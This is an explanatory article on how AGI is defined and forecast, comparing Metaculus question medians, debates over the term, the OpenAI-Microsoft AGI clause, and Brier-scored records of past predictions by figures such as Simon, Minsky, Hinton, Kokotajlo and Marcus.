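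The same curve can separate the effect of news from the effect of a changed definition. Suppose that in 2024 Ana expected the midpoint in 2032 and defined AGI as doing 99 percent of tasks, which gave her a date of 2043. By 2026 she has moved the midpoint to 2028 because of faster progress, and she now counts 90 percent as AGI, so her date is 2033, ten years earlier. If asked for her new date under her old definition, she would say 2039. News therefore accounts for four years of the change and the easier definition for six.

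### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, makes such comparisons easier because its questions have written resolution criteria, the conditions under which a question counts as answered. Many of the AGI dates that people quote come from two of its questions.

The easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test, answer at least 90 percent of a difficult set of Winograd schemas, and reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam. The same system must also learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

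The harder definition comes from Barnett (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A system has to do well on exam questions in dozens of subjects, solve job-interview programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car. It also has to pass a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, the test is "adversarial," so the judges try to expose the machine, presumably by looking for the kind of trivial failure that Walsh expects.

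The medians have moved a great deal since 2020, and in both directions.

| Date of forecast | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | About 2070 |
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | |
| Latest available, second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

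The figure for 2020 comes from Sarma and colleagues, and the one for March 2026 from a copy of the question on the Longterm Wiki. On Metaculus, the latest 50 percent range is September 2026 to November 2029 for the easier question and March 2028 to October 2036 for the harder one. Neither question had resolved. These forecasts probably predate Astra, because they put a quarter of the easier question's probability before September 23, 2026, and little should remain there once that date has passed.

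The median date for the harder question moved about 40 years earlier between 2020 and 2026. The question still requires the robot and the long Turing test, so an easier target can't explain the change. Most of it must reflect news about AI, although many new forecasters also joined. Smaller changes are harder to explain. The Metaculus median moved more than three years later between February and October 2025, then about three years earlier again, even though AI improved throughout. The forecasters' mood and changes in who was forecasting probably matter too.

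The easier question shows how a precise target can stop measuring what people care about. Blockchain News reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, counted three of its four conditions as met, leaving only *Montezuma's Revenge*. Astra's success with ARC Prize's unfamiliar games suggests that a current model might manage this one, but unlike those games, an Atari game keeps running while the player decides what to do. Someone also has to show that a single system meets all four conditions. Companies have little commercial reason to run that test, so the date depends partly on whether a researcher finds it interesting.

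Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting sites tend to produce early dates because they need checkable criteria, which are narrower and easier to meet than AGI in a broad sense. That is a good reason not to compare the 2030 forecast for the harder question directly with the 2047 forecast that surveyed researchers gave for HLMI. Traders in a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76 percent chance that a system meeting the harder criteria would not deserve to be called AGI. But narrow criteria can also delay a date, as *Montezuma's Revenge* shows.

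People who switch between the two questions can easily mistake the difference between them for a change in forecasters' views. Suppose a journalist reported the harder question's date in October 2025 (October 2033) and the easier question's date a year later (September 2027). Readers would think the forecast for AGI had moved six years earlier, but over that year forecasters moved the harder question's date about three years earlier and hardly moved the easier one's. How much of the six years reflects a change in their views depends on which question one follows, so it is better to report each separately.

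### Complaints from both sides

Some people complain that doubters raise the standard for AGI each time machines improve. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, argues that critics have moved the standard toward superintelligence. Its example is Gary Marcus, who helped write Hendrycks's definition but judged Astra by the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, some of which few people could do. But Marcus made the bet in 2024, before that definition came out and long before Astra, which weakens the example.

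There is better evidence that the term "AGI" itself has come to mean something more demanding. Ben Goertzel and the other researchers who popularized it used it for machines with broad abilities, and he told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point." Many people now use it for machines smarter than any person. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig used something like the older meaning in a 2023 essay, which argued that the breadth of language models already made them AGI.

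Morris and colleagues agreed that breadth is essential but replied that it isn't enough. A model that attempts any mathematics problem but often gets it wrong is broad but not dependable. The two sides disagree little about what GPT-4 could do, yet one definition dates AGI to 2023 and the other places GPT-4 on the lowest level.

Others complain that companies define AGI in ways that make it easier to reach. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered, adding that Fridman had not said the company must keep its value forever, according to Fortune (2026). Few researchers would accept that definition, because a program could build one such company by luck without being able to do most other work. In September Huang said again that AGI had arrived, but TechSpot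 points out that his reason had changed from the popularity of AI agents to the release of Astra.

Huang gave no definition the second time, and Marcus called the statement an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat." Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. An incentive wouldn't make Huang's claim false, but nobody can check the claim without a definition. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue more broadly in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who announce AGI mistake high benchmark scores for flexibility in the real world.

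The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is the same as in 2019, but Brockman didn't apply it. Forrester did apply its own criteria, which it had published in August 2025, 13 months before it announced that AGI had arrived, so it can't have written them to fit Astra. But its first stage of AGI requires only that a system work well in a specific domain under close supervision, which is less than most people mean by "general."

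### A contract that depended on AGI

Under the partnership that OpenAI and Microsoft began in 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. For years, both companies could lose a great deal of money depending on when AGI arrived, so OpenAI had a reason to declare it early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the claim. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording through the companies' announcements.

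The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" was too vague to settle such a dispute. According to documents that The Information described in 2024, the companies had agreed that AGI would exist only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. That is easier to check than "general intelligence," but it makes the date depend on prices and competition. A narrow system might earn the money if it had no rivals, and a fully general one might never do so if competitors sold something similar at cost.

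In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's remaining payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," and Willison concludes that this ended the AGI clause. Brockman mentioned at the Astra briefing that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. His welcome to the AGI era might have started a legal dispute over billions of dollars if he had made it five months earlier.

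### Whether the term means anything

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender consider the whole discussion misguided. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they write that the term "AGI" lacks a precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people offering them. The $100 billion test is good evidence for the second point. The first point holds for the word but not for every forecast that uses it, since the Metaculus criteria are precise enough to check. They could answer that assembling a model car and passing exams isn't general intelligence. A forecaster can accept that and still give a date, provided she says it is for those tasks.

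Yann LeCun objects to the word "general." In December 2025 he argued that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general because people can't imagine most of the problems they can't solve. His example was the optic nerve, which has about a million fibers. If each fiber is either on or off, the nerve can carry 2^1,000,000 different signals, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting those signals into two groups. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, each described by 32 bits, has at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) possible wirings. This is far smaller than the number of rules, so no brain could learn more than a tiny fraction of them.

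Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun's calculation rules out a mind that can learn everything, but it doesn't affect definitions that compare machines with people, because a machine can match human abilities however specialized they are. LeCun expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually, so he could accept every date in the Metaculus table and object only to the name of the event.

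## How past forecasts by believers and doubters turned out

A forecast can be scored only if it includes a date and a checkable event. Many famous statements about AI include neither. Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, but he gave no date or measurable limit, so critics can't strictly prove him wrong.

The Brier score is a common measure of error for forecasts stated as probabilities. When someone gives an event a probability p, the score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 1.

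### Believers who were too early

In a 1958 paper, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion," unless the rules barred it. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after that deadline. They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, but AI began solving famous problems in large numbers only in 2026. The theorem prediction was 28 years early if the Robbins proof counts as important, or 58 if only the later results do.

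Simon went further in a 1965 book, writing that machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do." Robots still can't do a plumber's job, more than 40 years after that deadline passed.

Marvin Minsky, a cofounder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in a 1967 book that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm." If a generation is 30 years, the deadline was 1997, when the best chess computer could only play chess. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. No such machine existed by 1978. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him, so the quote is weaker evidence about his judgment than the book.

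Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. People often misreport this as a prediction that every radiology job would disappear by 2021. By that year, programs could match specialists at finding certain diseases in certain kinds of image, but no program could do the whole job, which includes choosing scans and advising other doctors. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Five years was too short even for analyzing most of the images radiologists look at. His advice about training was worse than his forecast because it assumed that hospitals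 would need fewer radiologists as soon as software could read scans.

Some believers have expected advances too soon even in forecasts for a single year. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* grades several forecasts for that year. It rates Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so his forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36. An AI system solved one the next year.

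### Doubters whom machines overtook

Hubert Dreyfus is the usual example of an embarrassed doubter. In a 1965 RAND paper, he complained that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him. Dreyfus replied that he had described the programs of the time, not predicted what later ones would do. Under the rule used here, he made no scorable forecast about future chess programs. He was right, however, to mock Simon and Newell's ten-year deadline.

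Recent forecasts about mathematics missed more clearly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked tournament participants how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent and AI experts 8.6 percent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the view that powerful AI could come suddenly, had committed only to a probability of at least 16 percent.

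The mathematician Daniel Litt made a similar mistake. In March 2025 he bet money that AI would not be able by 2030 to write papers as good as those in the best journals. He had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81 percent or more, and a quarter gave 30 percent or less. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, objects that AI did not solve the problem alone, because Alpöge guided the work over months. But the question also counts substantial assistance, and Marcus describes Alpöge and Claude as solving the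 problem jointly, which qualifies by any ordinary reading. The proof has already passed its checks, so the only likely reason to wait before resolving the question is the Clay Institute's rule that two years must pass after publication before it awards a prize.

If the answer is yes, an expert who said 81 percent gets a score of 0.04 and one who said 30 percent gets 0.49. One event does not refute a forecast of 30 percent. The scores also make the optimists look better than they should, because the deadline was so distant. Spread evenly over 15 years, 81 percent by 2040 is a chance of about 10 percent a year, and 30 percent is about 2 percent a year. Hardly anyone on the panel can have thought it likely that AI would do this by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before the announcement, forecasters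 still expected the hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts that someone at dinner the night before the announcement asked him whether an AI proof was still several years off, and he advised against being sure of such things.

### Always twenty years away

Doubters often say that AGI has been twenty years away for seventy years. The evidence comes mostly from Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), which examined 95 predictions, made from 1950 on, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away, and experts did so about as often as amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people choose a date just before their own expected death, and found no support for it.

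The collection has only 95 predictions, few of them from the first decades of AI research, so it is weak evidence that the pattern held in every period. AI Impacts, which later corrected errors in the data, also noted that most of the predictions are statements people volunteered. Someone who expects AI soon is more likely to write a book about it, so volunteered predictions tend to give earlier dates than surveys do.

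Forecasters who keep predicting that AGI is the same number of years away aren't necessarily reasoning badly. If Ana thinks AGI has a 3.4 percent chance of arriving in any given year, her median forecast is always 20 years away. She has no reason to change her estimate as long as AGI hasn't arrived and she has learned nothing new about how hard it is.

A 2012 prediction that followed the pattern of naming a date 15 to 25 years away would have named a year between 2027 and 2037, a range that includes many of today's forecasts. Many forecasters no longer follow that pattern. The Metaculus median for the harder AGI question is four years away, and even Ege Erdil's median for full automation, 2040, is 14 years away.

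### Daniel Kokotajlo's dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has published more dated forecasts of AGI than almost anyone. By AGI he means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project, the group he works with, shows that his median forecast moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020, and then to 2027 at the end of 2022, where it stayed until early 2025. The table continues from the publication of the AI 2027 scenario, using the group's own figures.

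| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Median for AGI: 2028 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

The title of *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, has caused a lot of confusion. A note added to the scenario explains that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were later. Suppose Ana gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 45 percent for later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029. When the group published a new model around the end of 2025, several newspapers compared its median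 with the old most likely year and so exaggerated the delay. Kokotajlo's median had become about two and a half years later.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why Kokotajlo then moved his forecast back toward earlier dates. One milestone in the group's model is the automated coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo moved that date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months, not every 5.5 as he had assumed. He also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. It was a judgment about how hard the goal is, which nobody can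 check in the way they can check the growth rate.

The largest revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that all of them, including Kokotajlo, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system for which a company would give up its entire human research staff. They give AGI, in Kokotajlo's sense, a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Their main reason is METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be otherwise. The scenario reached that speed about five months later. Less than three months before the update, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance of reaching that speed by November.

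If the 1.7 figure is right, the pace of progress surprised the most aggressive forecasters in the field. That figure is uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press account, points out that there is little public evidence for METR's estimate of how much of Anthropic's speedup is due to AI. Different assumptions about how difficult the tests are would put the speedup itself anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. The group's own methods also give different dates for the superhuman researcher, ranging from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and thinks some people are overreacting to the report.

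None of Kokotajlo's forecast dates for AGI has passed yet, but some of his shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted, and later raised the estimate to 75 percent. At 75 percent, something the scenario expected after 12 months takes 16. That error is modest compared with Simon's, though the forecasters were grading themselves. In 2021, Kokotajlo also published a forecast of what AI would be like in 2026. Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, praises that forecast highly in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Two of the misses he lists are events that happened sooner than Kokotajlo expected. One was AI's first success against people at the board game Diplomacy, which came in 2022 instead of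 2025.

His median moved later three times after April 2025 and then earlier three times. He may be overreacting to each new result, or the news itself may have changed direction, but six revisions are too few to tell. His forecasts will also be harder to score from now on, because in August 2026 AI Futures Project began making its forecasts conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. If governments or companies do slow it down, and 2027 ends without a superhuman researcher, the forecast will count as neither right nor wrong.

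### Gary Marcus's bets

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage set out a bet on whether AI systems will be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If they can, Marcus, who took the doubters' side, will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide the result, so the table shows only what the evidence suggests so far.

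| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film and explain its plot | Open; images are still a weak point for leading models |
| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions about it reliably | Probably close |
| 3. Write short biographies without inventing facts | Open; depends on reliability |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours | Partly done; near-perfect scores on ARC Prize's small games |
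| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Open; depends on reliability |
| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Open; the Riemann proof is far longer, but an expert guided it |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little human help | No good evidence |
| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little human help | No good evidence |
| 9. Make Nobel-caliber discoveries with little human help | Disputed; AI has solved major mathematical problems |
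| 10. Turn any published proof into a form a computer can check | Probably close, given the length of the Riemann proof in Lean |

Marcus had predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. By his own count he was right, as the total was still zero in September 2026. The mathematical results from November make that count harder to defend, at least for the tenth task.

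Even so, Marcus is in a strong position. Even if AI does the other seven tasks, Brundage still needs one of the three that call for a great book, screenplay or discovery. A reader who commented on Marcus and Brundage noted that few people could do any of those three and that they seem closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Brundage also risks ten times as much as he can win, so the bet makes sense for him only if his chance of winning is at least 91 percent (20,000 / 22,000). An older forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put it at 17 percent. A loss would be evidence that he was overconfident, but not that AGI is far away.

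An earlier offer from Marcus looks much worse for him. In 2022 he offered to bet Musk $100,000 that by the end of 2029 AI would be able to do no more than two of five tasks: understand films, understand novels, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write bug-free code and convert proofs. Musk didn't accept, but forecasters on Metaculus gave AI a 96 percent chance of doing at least three of the tasks before 2030. So they expected Marcus to win the later bet but lose this one. The two lists of tasks overlap heavily, and the bets differ mainly in the deadline, the pass mark and the three tasks that almost nobody can do.

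### Capability and deployment

Doubters seem to have a better record on when people will use AI widely than on what it will be able to do. Carmakers' promises of large driverless fleets mostly failed, and hospitals kept hiring radiologists. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, but that September this was not true of the software industry as a whole. The doubters' worst forecasts, on the Olympiad, Litt's bet and the Millennium Prize, were all about what AI would be able to do.

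Doubters have done badly on capability mainly in forecasts made since 2022 that looked several years ahead. The three clearest examples all come from mathematics, so they may be weak evidence about work that is harder to check. Simon's and Minsky's earlier forecasts were also about what machines could do, and the people who doubted them were right for decades. Those who doubted Musk's and McLau's forecasts about 2025 were right too.

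The deployment cases are hardly more varied. The carmakers' promises concern one technology, and each company had heard what the others were promising, so a dozen failures among them are not a dozen separate pieces of evidence. Even if cars and radiology count as two independent cases, doubters would have the more accurate forecast in both a quarter of the time if they and believers were equally good at forecasting deployment. Some cases also favor the believers. Rodney Brooks was too pessimistic about robotaxis that let riders choose where to go. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion within nine months of its release, according to the AI Futures Project.

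Writers also repeat Simon's and Hinton's forecasts because they failed so memorably, while few collect the cautious predictions that came true or the confident denials that proved wrong. Someone who doubts the deadline in every bold prediction will usually be right without knowing anything about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's questions are fairer evidence because it wrote them and collected the answers before anyone knew the outcomes. But Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field still has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities deserve trust.

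A better comparison would pair questions about capability and deployment for the same job. Forecasters could give one probability that by 2030 software will read chest X-rays more accurately than the median radiologist, and another that American hospitals will employ fewer radiologists in 2030 than in 2025. If they did this for twenty or thirty occupations, chosen before anyone knew which would change, researchers could tell whether doubters understand deployment better or have just been lucky with cars and hospitals.
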